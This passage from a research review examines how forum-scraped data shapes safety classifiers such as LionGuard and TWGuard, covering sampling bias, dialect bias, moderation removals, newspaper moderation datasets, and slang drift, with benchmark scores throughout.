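Harmful forum posts often insult or threaten somebody, so the harm is in the words themselves, whereas a harmful prompt usually asks for something, such as instructions for fraud or a false news story, and may be polite. Tasawong and colleagues criticize RabakBench on these grounds, arguing that because it comes from forums, it mostly records people talking to each other.

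The first LionGuard let through about two-thirds of SimpleSafetyTests, a benchmark of requests for information or instructions about matters such as suicide, violence and scams. That result fits this explanation, because most of the unsafe texts in LionGuard's training data were merely rude or profane comments.

The Taiwanese data shows how hard it is to find real examples of harmful prompts. Chu and colleagues' annotators found only 48 among the 930 screened chatbot prompts, compared with 621 unsafe texts among the PTT items. Forum text and prompts generated by a language model made up for the shortage.

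As a result, TWGuard's test reveals little about real chatbot use. If its 133 unsafe texts have the same mix of sources as the whole dataset, only about five are prompts that somebody typed to a chatbot. Missing one of those five would lower recall on real prompts by 20 percentage points but barely change the overall score.

Chu and colleagues tested TWGuard on one outside set of real prompts, the English-language conversations in ToxicChat. TWGuard had an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.538 for Llama Guard 3, but they took the second figure from another paper, so the test conditions may have differed. The result is good evidence that training on Taiwanese text did not damage the model's general ability, but it does not measure how well TWGuard detects harmful prompts from Taiwanese users.

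Chatbot replies resemble forum posts even less, and the first LionGuard's developers mainly intended it to check replies. On replies in Tasawong and colleagues' benchmark, LionGuard 2 had an average PR-AUC of 0.564, the lowest of the 20 systems with a score. This is partly because the benchmark includes languages that LionGuard 2 doesn't support, but it also scored lower than Llama Guard 3 on English replies about general topics (0.739 against 0.921).

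### Harms missing from expert lists

Researchers who read forum posts as reports of harm want to know what happened to the writers, so it doesn't matter how closely the posts resemble chatbot prompts. Rowe and colleagues started with the 575,000 Reddit posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, that their filter had flagged as describing AI harms. A language model extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones and arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing list of harms.

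Two of the researchers compared the result with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list of 24 kinds of risk. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three, among them the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. They also included several harms that the MIT list lacked:

- unequal treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that manage them
- products that use customers' data to train AI without proper consent
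- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI too early
- grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion

The last of these categories contains about 8,500 posts, which peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. This timing suggests that the category is unlikely to be an artefact of how the language model sorted the posts. But more than half of the posts came from three communities devoted to chatbots, so they cannot show how common such grief is among users in general.

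The team refined the filter's instructions on sets of 124 and then 310 hand-labelled posts. In the final check on 100 posts, two researchers judged each of the filter's decisions separately and then settled their disagreements. They found a precision of 0.70, which means roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not about AI harms. Rowe and colleagues accepted this because later steps could discard irrelevant posts but could not recover missing ones.

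They also checked the categories assigned to 60 posts and found 89.2% of the labels correct. The two researchers initially agreed on only about 72% of those posts, so the category sizes are rough estimates. This imprecision is less of a problem for discovering a new harm than for measuring how common it is.

None of the four harms fits LionGuard's seven categories, and a safety classifier could not detect most of them anyway. For example, a post by someone mourning a chatbot can help people decide what AI companies should prevent, but the text itself is harmless, so it would be labeled safe in a classifier's training data.

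### Harms that general detectors do not recognise

Researchers can also learn about local or community-specific harm without forums. *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-generated images of people who are blind or have low vision and of people with dwarfism, without using forum text. Members of each community had written 400 prompts describing how they wanted to be shown in everyday life, and three image models turned these into 1,200 images per group.

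Existing detectors, including LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma2, rated all the images safe. But five disability experts, researchers with established ties to the communities, judged about 35% of them harmful, including images of blind people wearing blindfolds and of adults with dwarfism as fantasy characters. The experts had drawn up six kinds of harm for each group, and two disability organisations had helped to refine them.

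Giving the detectors these written guidelines did not solve the problem. The specialised safety models had F1 scores between 0 and 0.31, below random guessing. General models did better when the researchers showed them a few labelled examples or turned the guidelines into yes-or-no questions. With these methods, GPT-4o reached 0.50 for images of blind people and 0.78 for images of people with dwarfism. Small models trained on fewer than 100 images per group scored up to 0.48 and 0.59 respectively.

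These results support using local examples, since a written description of the harm was not enough. But Xu and colleagues got their examples by working with people who knew the communities. A search of old forum posts would probably have missed many of these harms, because they originate in the output of image models and have few real-world counterparts.

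## Whose speech and whose harms are missing from a forum?

Forum posts come from people who know about the forum, choose to write there and pick subjects they think others want to read about. Each of these steps leaves people out. A classifier trained on the posts may miss abuse in languages that few posters use, or flag the everyday speech of groups that rarely post.

### Users, posters and frequent posters

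Most US adults do not belong to anything like a forum. *Online Community and Connection in America* (McClain, Gottfried and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly four in ten are part of an online community, a term that covers Facebook groups and video games as well as Reddit. The share is about half among adults under 30.

Reddit's users are a smaller and more unusual group. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 US adults, 26% of whom said they used Reddit. About 40% of college graduates did, compared with 15% of people with a high school education or less, and men were more likely to use it than women. The age gap was wider. Search Engine Journal's article on the same survey, *Pew*, gives 48% for adults under 30 and 6% for those 65 and over.

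Those who regularly get news on Reddit are fewer again, 9% of US adults in August 2026 according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026). A profile of this group from a year earlier, Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025), allows a comparison with WhatsApp, where most messages are private:

| Share of regular news users who are | Reddit | WhatsApp |
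|---|---|---|
| Women | 32% | 59% |
| Aged 18–29 | 39% | 19% |
| Aged 65 and over | 2% | 14% |
| Educated to high school or less | 28% | 51% |
| Hispanic | 17% | 52% |

People aged 65 and over make up more than a fifth of US adults but only 2% of these Reddit users. Both columns describe people who read the sites, who may differ from the people who write on them.

A small minority of users often writes most of what appears on a social site. Wojcik and Hughes (2019), in *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, linked survey answers to respondents' Twitter accounts and found that the most active 10% of US adults on the site wrote 80% of all tweets by US adults.

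Opening posts on Reddit may be less concentrated. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from 89,346 accounts. Every account wrote at least one post, so 47,808 posts came from accounts posting again. Even if the most active 1% of accounts had written all of those, they would have produced only about 36% of the total. But the analysis covered only posts that opened a thread and received at least two comments. LionGuard's data consists largely of comments, and two people can exchange many comments in a single thread. Counting comments per account before labelling would show whether a few people dominate.

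A developer who collects only the most visible posts also filters speech by popularity. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, asked Reddit's AI search tool 10,000 questions, three times each, and compared the comments it used with others in the same threads. The tool favoured comments that were already prominent and written in formal, directive language, and it used fewer accounts of personal experience. Foo and Khoo avoided this filter by sampling comments at random rather than by popularity.

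There is much less information about HardwareZone's users. In its *2024-2025 Annual Online Safety Report*, submitted to Singapore's media regulator, the forum's operator says that it does not capture users' locations and that its age check stores only whether a person is 18 or older. That is not enough to work out the forum's mix of ages, ethnic groups or home languages.

The age check may also change who uses the forum. People who want to see "mature" posts must now verify their age through Singpass, Singapore's national digital identity. The Online Citizen's *HardwareZone’s Singpass age-verification move stirs privacy backlash amid broader online safety push* (2026) reports that users objected on privacy grounds and pointed to declining activity. If those who care most about anonymity leave, posts from 2026 will come from a different group than the 2020–2023 comments used to build LionGuard.

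The largest of LionGuard's Reddit sources is r/singapore. *Understanding Toxicity Triggers on Reddit in the Context of Singapore* (Chong and Kwak, 2022) reports that it had 473,000 members in January 2022, more than any other online community for Singaporeans. The membership count doesn't show who the members are, and some of them probably live outside Singapore.

### Malay and Tamil speakers in Singapore

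In Singapore's 2020 census, about 48% of residents aged five and over named English as the language they spoke most at home, 30% Mandarin, 9% Malay and 2.5% Tamil. The training data for *LionGuard 2* contains almost no texts wholly in Malay or Tamil. Words from both languages appear only where people mixed them into Singlish, because the source forums are mainly in English.

The sampling frame includes Malay speakers who post on HardwareZone in English, but it leaves out what Malay speakers write to one another in Malay and most of the abuse they might receive in that language.

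Other people often post about these same groups. Chong and Kwak used Perspective to score all comments on r/singapore from January to July 2021. The names of Singapore's three largest ethnic groups, Chinese, Malay and Indian, stood out among the words typical of toxic comments. Racism and xenophobia was one of eight themes in the harmless comments that drew at least two toxic replies. Foo and Khoo's keyword search, which included "indian" and "curry", added more posts of this kind. The resulting data includes many comments about Indians by English-speaking posters, but it would include a caste insult in Tamil only by chance.

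Missing training text does not always produce a weak classifier, as the F1 scores in *LionGuard 2* show:

| Test and classifier | Singlish | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SGHateCheck*, LionGuard 2 | 0.988 | 0.921 | 0.645 |
| *SGHateCheck*, Llama Guard 3 | 0.859 | 0.791 | 0.721 |
| SGToxicGuard, LionGuard 2 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.715 |
| SGToxicGuard, Llama Guard 3 | 0.947 | 0.908 | 0.876 |

LionGuard 2 does well in Malay because its embedding model gives a Malay insult and its English equivalent similar numbers, so the classifier can apply what it learned from Singlish. This fails in Tamil, where every embedding model the team tried did poorly and adding machine-translated Tamil made the results worse. Llama Guard 3, which had no Singaporean training data, beats LionGuard 2 in Tamil on both tests.

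The Malay scores still don't show whether a classifier recognises insults that only Malay speakers use, because nobody collected such insults for the tests. *SGHateCheck* adapts an English test suite, and RabakBench's Malay and Tamil texts are translations from Singlish, so both test whether a classifier recognises harms already known in English when they appear in another language.

### Harm that leaves no public post

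Some harms happen outside forums, which contain at most what people say about them afterwards. A scammer, for example, contacts victims by phone or private message. A controlling partner makes threats at home and may read whatever the victim posts.

Chong and Kwak also found the theme "exposés of scams". A post exposing a scam is a warning, so an annotator should label it safe, but the post might not quote the scammer's messages. A developer could therefore collect thousands of these posts and still have few examples of the text that a scam detector needs to catch. If annotators labelled the warnings unsafe because they mention fraud, the classifier would learn to block posts from people trying to help.

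Forum searches can reveal harms that people do not post about. HardwareZone lists search terms that make the site display advice or a helpline, among them "phishing", "sexual harassment" and "tired of living". The operator also links "bedok reservoir", a lake in eastern Singapore, to a suicide helpline. A general safety tool would probably treat this as only a place name. A scraper would miss records like these, which the operator holds, because it copies only what people published.

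Text scrapers also leave out voice messages and pictures. If someone posts an insulting picture with a harmless caption, only the caption enters the dataset. Voice messages matter most for people who speak a language more easily than they write it, which probably includes some older speakers of Hokkien and Tamil.

Some harms go unmentioned because people have grown used to them. Dai and colleagues found that posts on r/ChatGPT about particular uses, such as programming, became rarer over three years while the number of ChatGPT users kept growing. They suggest that these uses may have become too routine to seem worth a post, though discussion may also have moved to specialised forums. People could similarly stop posting about a familiar harm, such as landlords refusing to rent to Indian tenants, even if it remained just as common.

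### When ordinary speech looks toxic

Dialect bias is a classifier's tendency to flag a group's ordinary speech as toxic more often than comparable speech by others. Two studies from 2019 documented it for African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In one of them, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all of the classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in tweets in the dialect.

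Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that annotators more often marked tweets as toxic when they had features of African American English. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was in, the annotators marked fewer tweets in African American English as offensive.

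Skewed participation can produce the same bias even when every label is correct. Suppose 100 forum posts contain a certain word. Outsiders wrote 90 of them and used the word as an insult in 72. Members of the group the word describes wrote the other ten, and one of those is abusive. In the training data, 73% of posts with the word are unsafe, so the classifier learns to treat the word as strong evidence that a post is unsafe. If an operator uses the classifier on the group's own chats, where 10% of uses are abusive, about nine in ten of the flags that the word triggers will be wrong.

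Later tests on large language models had similar results. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Kezar and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on posts containing slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed. The models did worst on posts with signs that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three models on 60 language varieties and found that their toxicity judgements changed with the dialect. The models in both studies are now at least about two years old, and newer ones may do better.

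Indirect evidence from Singlish suggests that unusual spelling alone can affect a classifier. The *LionGuard 2* paper added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case to RabakBench's Singlish texts. The F1 score of OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 0.640 to 0.522, while LionGuard 2's fell only from 0.871 to 0.856. Random typing errors are not a dialect, though, and F1 does not show whether OpenAI's tool missed more harm or raised more false alarms.

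HardwareZone's operator acknowledges that outsiders can misread local speech. It says posts its system classes as "mature" often contain local slang, mild insults or edgy jokes that break no rules but that younger readers may misunderstand. Under the plan it gave the regulator, the site hides these posts from anyone who has not passed the age check. A program that scrapes the forum without logging in would therefore miss many of the rude but harmless posts used to train a classifier not to flag such speech as harmful.

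A developer can test directly for dialect bias by running the classifier on only a few hundred harmless messages from each group of speakers and comparing the share it flags in each group. The messages have to come from the speakers themselves, so the developer cannot collect them from a forum where those speakers rarely post.

### What reweighting can repair

Pollsters correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. In the survey that Gottfried and Park describe, Pew weights the answers to match census figures on age, sex, education and ethnicity. A developer could try the same with forum posts.

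Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population but wrote only 3% of a sample of 1,000 posts. Each of its 30 posts gets a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.03 = 10, and each of the other 970 gets 0.70 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.72. The group's posts now count for 30% of the total, which matches its share of the population.

The correction makes estimates less precise, because so much depends on 30 posts. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

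1,000² ÷ (30 × 10² + 970 × 0.72²) ≈ 285

The weighted sample is therefore about as precise as 285 posts drawn in the right proportions. For a share near 50%, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 6. One wrong label on the group's posts shifts the estimate by a percentage point. If five people wrote all 30 posts, the estimate is even less precise, since posts by the same person tend to be alike.

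Weighting also assumes that the members of a group who post resemble those who don't. The 6% of older Americans who use Reddit are probably more comfortable with technology than their peers. Counting each of them ten times would amplify their views and experiences without adding anyone else's. Weighting can't represent a group that wrote no posts.

Most forums do not record the information needed for weighting. A developer can count posts written in Tamil but not English posts by Tamil speakers. Guessing a writer's ethnicity from style would add errors, and many writers would object to it.

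Pew reduces the need for heavy weights by inviting more people from groups it would otherwise under-represent. It sent 9.4% of its 2025 invitations to heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods with low levels of education, which held only 1.4% of the population, and wrote to households there in both English and Spanish. A dataset developer can do something similar by looking for places where people write in Malay or Tamil, or by asking speakers of those languages to contribute.

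### Coverage or proportion?

Developers can reasonably answer complaints about skewed samples by arguing that a detector, unlike an opinion poll, doesn't need to represent a population. It needs varied examples of each harmful expression, and harmless uses of the same words, in whatever proportions train it best. LionGuard 2 raised the share of unsafe texts for this reason. If the training data includes 200 varied and correctly labelled uses of "ceca", it matters little whether the people who wrote them match Singapore's population.

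The reply is right about training if the data contain the necessary expressions, but that depends partly on how many posts come from each group. Suppose one in every 100 posts by a group's members contains a particular kind of insult. A sample with 30 of their posts has about a 26% chance of including it at least once, and a sample with 300 has about a 95% chance. Giving the 30 posts ten times the weight leaves the chance at 26%. Good coverage may therefore require more posts from a small group than would be proportional to its share of the population.

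A safety dataset also has to include harmless speech. A developer who gathers every known slur but no everyday conversation from the people who will use the system may still end up with dialect bias.

An unrepresentative forum can be enough for noticing a new harm. Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They calculate that their monitoring method would have detected the increase by October 2024, months before the company publicly acknowledged the problem. They warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, but this skew did not hide the increase.

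The reply fails when the question is how common a harm is. An OpenAI study that Dai and colleagues cite found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. A count of Reddit posts could not have produced that figure, because people post about what strikes them as new or upsetting. It also could not show how many people were harmed, since one person may write ten posts and another none.

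It also fails when a developer wants to compare error rates between groups. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of most people's harmless posts but 20% of one group's. With only 30 harmless posts from that group, the classifier would flag about six, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from roughly 10% to 37%, so the developer could not be sure the rates differed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a test would need about 200 harmless posts from each group.

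A proportional sample would also contain too few texts from small groups. If 1,000 test texts matched the languages that Singaporeans speak at home, only about 25 would be in Tamil. A classifier that got all 25 wrong could still be right on 97.5% of the whole sample, so the overall accuracy figure could hide the problem. The developer needs a test with roughly equal numbers of texts from each group, chosen at random within the group, and a separate score for each group.

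## What had moderators already removed?

A scrape contains only the posts that were still on the forum when it was made. Foo and Khoo gave this as one reason so few of their comments were unsafe, since moderators often remove the most toxic ones. Their data therefore does not measure how much abuse people in Singapore tried to post. It probably also has too little of the most explicit abuse, which a classifier still has to detect in unmoderated text, such as messages to a chatbot.

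### How HardwareZone holds posts back

Some posts submitted to HardwareZone never appear on the site, so no scraper could have copied them. In its safety report to the regulator, HardwareZone describes a model trained on posts that its moderators had judged highly objectionable. The model gives each submitted post a "harmful" score. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the post and alerts the moderators, who review it. Posts with lower scores go online, and moderators may remove them later, on their own initiative or after a user's report.

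According to published figures, moderators removed 181 items between April 2024 and March 2025, 124 in response to 178 user reports and 57 proactively. They also suspended or banned 17 accounts. Sexual content made up 152 of the removals. These totals are approximate, because the categories of removals after user reports add up to 129, not 124. If the forum received a million posts that year, moderators removed about one in 5,500, far too few to explain why unsafe comments were scarce in LionGuard's data.

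But the count may leave out most of what disappeared. HardwareZone does not state whether the count includes posts that the model blocked at submission. The published categories do not include racial or religious hatred, so removals of xenophobic posts may be missing. The figures also cover a period after LionGuard's data collection, which ran from 2020 to 2023. HardwareZone reports a notable drop from the previous reporting year and attributes it to bans on persistent offenders. Foo and Khoo's explanation is plausible, but nobody has published the numbers needed to test it.

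Moderators removed 105 items after 133 reports of sexual content, but only nine after 25 reports of cyberbullying. Several reports may concern the same post, so these figures don't give exact removal rates, but they suggest that much of what users reported as bullying stayed online, where a scraper could collect it.

### What removal does to the numbers

Suppose that people submit 1,000 posts to a forum and 10% of them are unsafe. Moderators remove 80% of the unsafe posts and 1% of the safe ones:

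| | Submitted | Removed | Left for the scraper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Safe | 900 | 9 | 891 |
| Total | 1,000 | 89 | 911 |
| Share unsafe | 10% | 90% | 2.2% |

A developer who finds that 2.2% of scraped posts are unsafe cannot tell whether few people posted abuse or moderators removed most of it. Scraping ten times as many posts would only make the 2.2% estimate more precise. Enrichment would raise the share of unsafe texts in the dataset, but by drawing more heavily on the same 20 unsafe texts that remained after moderation.

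The result depends mainly on what share of unsafe posts the moderators catch. If they removed only 10% of them, 90 of the 981 posts left to scrape would be unsafe, or 9.2%, which is close to the true rate.

The lower removal rate seems closer to the truth for large Reddit communities. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) studied 97 of the most popular communities. They looked for comments that broke any of eight norms most of these communities enforce, including norms against bigotry, personal attacks and misogynistic slurs. They trained a classifier for each community to distinguish removed comments from surviving ones. They then ran all 97 classifiers on random samples of surviving comments and paid people to check some of the comments that at least 80 classifiers had flagged.

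By one estimate, about 6% of comments in 2016–17 and 4% in December 2020 broke at least one norm. Moderators had removed only about one in 20 of these comments from the first period and one in ten from the second.

The eight norms also cover milder offences, such as complaining about moderators or telling someone that they are too sensitive, and some of the communities deliberately allow vulgarity. The rates therefore do not show that moderators overlooked nine out of ten serious threats. They also may not apply to HardwareZone, where a model checks each post before publication. Even so, they make it risky to assume that moderation explains most of the shortage of unsafe text in a scrape.

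### Why the survivors differ in kind

Whether moderators remove a post depends on what it says, so the remaining posts are not a fair sample of the forum, as they would be if a server failure had wiped out every tenth post. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and the usual remedies work poorly on it because the surviving posts carry little information about the lost ones.

A forum might receive 100 abusive posts, of which 50 contain a well-known slur and 50 use coded language that only regulars understand. If moderators remove 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, five posts with the slur and 40 coded ones remain. The coded share of abusive posts has risen from 50% to 89%. A developer who knew both removal rates could correct for this by weighting the posts, but forums rarely publish those rates.

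Park and colleagues found that Reddit moderators were most likely to remove pornographic links and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and misogynistic or vulgar comments. A scrape of the communities they studied would therefore contain too little bigotry relative to vulgarity. Uneven removal may be another reason why LionGuard's dataset has so few "hateful" comments compared with "toxic" ones.

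Sometimes a whole community disappears. Park and colleagues started with a list of 100 communities, but three, including r/Incels and r/The_Donald, no longer existed on Reddit when the researchers collected the surviving comments. A developer scraping Reddit's pages then would have found nothing from either of those two.

Posts that survive moderation are still worth collecting because they include plenty of the coded abuse that existing filters miss. But if a forum's filter is effective, few of the remaining posts will contain explicit local abuse, such as a death threat in Singlish. General safety datasets don't fill this gap, since they contain many threats but hardly any in Singlish.

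### Seconds or years later

How much is missing also depends on when the site was copied. Editors usually remove personal attacks from Wikipedia's discussion pages quickly, so *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of those attacks, reconstructed the comments from the site's edit history instead of using a current snapshot. The edit history keeps text after it is removed from the page.

Reddit has no public edit history of this kind, so researchers have to collect comments before moderators remove them. Park and colleagues used removed comments that an earlier team had gathered between May 2016 and March 2017. That team's program saved comments from 100 communities as people posted them, then requested each one again 24 hours later. In 2,831,664 cases, a removal notice had replaced the text. The method misses comments that moderators removed after the first day and those that an automatic filter removed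 before the program could save them.

Pushshift, a large Reddit archive that people often treat as complete, lacks many of the comments that moderators removed. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) used moderators' public replies explaining removals to identify removed comments, then searched for them in Pushshift. About 20,000 were recovered, but another 21,000, or about half the total, were not in the archive. The share missing among all removals could be higher or lower, because the study covered only those that a moderator explained publicly.

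LionGuard's two sources probably have different gaps as a result. Its Reddit comments come from Pushshift, which may have saved some before moderators removed them. If the team copied HardwareZone's 2020 threads in 2023, the copies lacked everything moderators had deleted by then.

On HardwareZone, the typical time between a user's report and moderators' action ranged from 12 minutes to 11 hours, depending on the category. If users report posts soon after they appear, a program that visits once a day will miss most of what moderators remove.

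A developer can measure part of what moderators removed by copying a sample of threads within minutes of posting and again a month later, then comparing the copies. Writers will have deleted some of the missing posts themselves, and whether a developer may use any deleted post is a question of consent. Neither copy would include posts blocked before publication.

### Datasets that include moderators' decisions

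Forum operators can fill the gap, because they often keep the posts they reject. Several newspapers have shared such records with researchers.

The best-known collection comes from the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. In *One Million Posts*, Schabus, Skowron and Trapp (2017) published 1,011,773 reader comments, including 62,320 that moderators had either taken down after they appeared or blocked before publication. Each comment comes with its article, its place in the thread, readers' votes and a numeric ID for its writer.

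Professional moderators also labelled 11,773 of the posts by content. In a test, three moderators each labelled the same 1,000 random posts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.3 and 0.6, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even professionals working for the same newspaper often disagreed about what counted as off-topic, inappropriate or discriminating.

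The German newspaper Rheinische Post supplied comments from November 2018 to June 2020, all of which moderators had checked before publication. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, 2021) contains 85,000 of these comments, each up to 500 characters long: all 7,141 that moderators had blocked and a random sample of the others. Five crowdworkers judged whether each comment was publishable and, if not, why. Researchers can therefore compare moderators' decisions with crowdworkers' judgements of the same comments.

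*Automating News Comment Moderation with Limited Resources* (Shekhar, Pranjić and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest collection, which has over 60 million comments from two Croatian newspapers, 24sata and Večernji List, and the Estonian weekly Eesti Ekspress. The Croatian papers recorded which rule each blocked comment had broken, but Ekspress recorded only that a comment was blocked. *Datasets of Slovene and Croatian Moderated News Comments* (Ljubešić, Erjavec and Fišer, 2018) describes an earlier release of comments from 24sata and a Slovene news site, encrypted so that researchers can train classifiers without being able to read the abuse.

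Assenmacher and colleagues also counted the blocked comments in the three papers' data. The table adds Der Standard and another German newspaper dataset, from *No Time Like the Present* (2022), which includes comments that moderators rejected before publication.

| Source | Comments | Removed or blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24sata | 21.5 million | 454,000 | 2.1% |
| Večernji List | 9.6 million | 447,000 | 4.6% |
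| Der Standard | 1.01 million | 62,000 | 6.2% |
| German newspaper, 2018–2020 | 256,000 | 17,000 | 6.6% |
| Eesti Ekspress | 31.5 million | 2.8 million | 8.9% |

The share of comments removed can also change within one forum. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) reports that moderators at Der Standard deleted only 2.4% of comments in 2021, though that figure may not count comments blocked before publication. All of these percentages also depend on what each newspaper forbids and how strictly it enforces its rules, so they don't measure how much harmful speech readers wrote.

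### Is a removed post a harmful post?

Using moderators' decisions as ready-made labels, with removed posts marked unsafe and the rest marked safe, mislabels some posts in both groups.

Moderators remove many posts that harm nobody. The rules at 24sata forbid threats and hate speech, but also advertising, off-topic comments, writing in capitals, any language other than Croatian and any script other than Latin. A classifier trained on all the removed comments could learn to treat Cyrillic letters, which many Serbs use, as a sign of harm. In Singapore, a classifier trained on comments removed under a similar rule would learn to flag ordinary comments that mix languages.

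Most of the comments that Reddit moderators removed in 2016–17 seem to have been removed for reasons other than breaking one of the eight norms, such as a community's own rules about subject or format. Park and colleagues estimate that more than 16 million comments that broke one of these norms stayed online in that period, and that moderators removed just under 5% of all such comments. That implies about 0.8 million removals for breaking the norms, out of 2.8 million removals in total, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same comments.

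Reddit's records usually don't include the reason a comment was removed. In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan (2019) released more than two million comments that moderators had removed from 100 communities, without knowing why they had been removed. To make the data more useful, he labelled over 40,000 of them by the norm they had broken.

Moderators also respond to things outside the comment's text. In *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments*, Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which posts Der Standard had removed. They used equal numbers of removed and surviving posts, so guessing would be right half the time. A neural network that saw only the comment was right 66% of the time. Adding the article's title raised this to 70%, and adding the share of the writer's other posts that had stayed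 online raised it to 73%.

The models were simple by current standards, and a newer one might do better. But they did better when given the writer's history, which suggests that moderators treat some people's posts with more suspicion, or that some people repeatedly break rules in ways that a single comment does not reveal. A safety classifier is usually given one text and no information about its writer, so it cannot learn this part of the moderators' decisions.

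The Rheinische Post data supports the same conclusion. Assenmacher and colleagues trained models on the crowdworkers' majority labels and on the moderators' decisions, then measured how often a model ranked a random rejected comment above a random accepted one. The best model did so 91% of the time with the crowdworkers' labels, but only 79% with the moderators' decisions. All five crowdworkers rejected only 419 comments in the whole dataset, so they unanimously rejected at most 6% of the 7,141 that moderators had blocked. The moderators knew the newspaper's rules and often the commenter, so they weren't necessarily wrong, but their decisions are not a substitute for labels of whether the text itself is harmful.

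### What an unremoved post can hide

The other half of the assumption is that surviving posts are safe. ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026, is a benchmark of 4,000 Bluesky posts that can be used to test this. Bluesky publishes its posts and its moderation service's labels as live streams. The team saved 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025 and drew four sets of 1,000. The service had labelled about 1% of the saved posts. Two people judged each sampled post under Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled any remaining disagreements.

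| Set of 1,000 posts | Judged unsafe by people | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Labelled for one of nine harms | 83.7% | 100% |
| Unlabelled, but similar to labelled posts | 34.6% | 0% |
| From verified organisations | 0% | 0% |

The team left out spam and drew equally on nine kinds of harm, which makes the labelled set a favourable test of moderators' decisions. Even so, people judged about one in six of the posts in it safe.

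The errors among unlabelled posts are more serious. More than a third of the posts in the third set were unsafe, but the team had picked them from 40 million posts as likely misses. In the random set, the service had found only 12% of the unsafe posts, though that estimate is based on fewer than 30 posts.

If a developer randomly selected unlabelled posts to use as safe examples, about 2% would be mislabelled. These errors would be concentrated among posts that closely resemble the unsafe examples, where a classifier most needs correct labels. Posts from verified organisations avoid this problem, since people judged none of them unsafe, but a classifier would learn little about harmless swearing from announcements by universities and government agencies.

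Rules also transfer badly between settings. Majumdar and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4, a safety model trained on its developer's categories of harm, on the random posts. Its F1 score was 0.14 with those categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from. Even the two Croatian newspapers have different rules. 24sata has a rule against trolling, which is not in Večernji List's rules, while Večernji List permanently bans people who use several accounts.

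What a forum tolerates can matter more than its written rules. Foo and Khoo quote a comment from August 2020 that uses "ceca" as a slur and was still on HardwareZone when they collected it. If they had used the forum's removals as labels, that comment would have been labelled safe, and the classifier would have learned to miss similar insults.

Removal records are more useful for finding harmful posts than for labelling them. Schabus and colleagues chose ten articles where moderators had filtered out an unusually high share of comments, then had moderators label all 2,599 posts on those articles by content. Together with the 1,000 random posts, these included 303 inappropriate and 282 discriminating posts. They also included 580 that were merely off-topic, which a removal label could have mixed in with the harmful ones.

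A developer in Singapore could ask HardwareZone for a sample of the posts its system blocked, with the score and the moderator's decision for each, and have local annotators relabel them. Those records would also show how many posts the system blocks, which is needed to test Foo and Khoo's explanation.

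## How quickly does slang make the data out of date?

Even a forum's complete records would show only how people wrote there at the time. Nobody has established a general rate at which such data becomes outdated. Published experiments suggest that a gap of several years lowers a classifier's F1 by anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.1, after allowing for other differences between the years. The drop on new terms themselves is much larger.

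Both local classifiers already rely on old text. LionGuard's forum comments end in 2023, and the second version reused that collection. Chu and colleagues published TWGuard in 2026, but its PTT posts come from a corpus released in 2019. Foo and Khoo list their static snapshot as a limitation and expect LionGuard to become less effective as Singlish changes.

### Four kinds of slang drift

Slang drift means that the words that carry a harmful meaning change over time, as do the meanings of those words. The simplest kind is a new term. After China's televised Spring Festival gala in February 2024, people began using 春山学 ("spring mountain philosophy") to mock those who scheme at a group's expense. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a sentence containing the term to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. The model invented a meaning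 for the term and misjudged the sentence.

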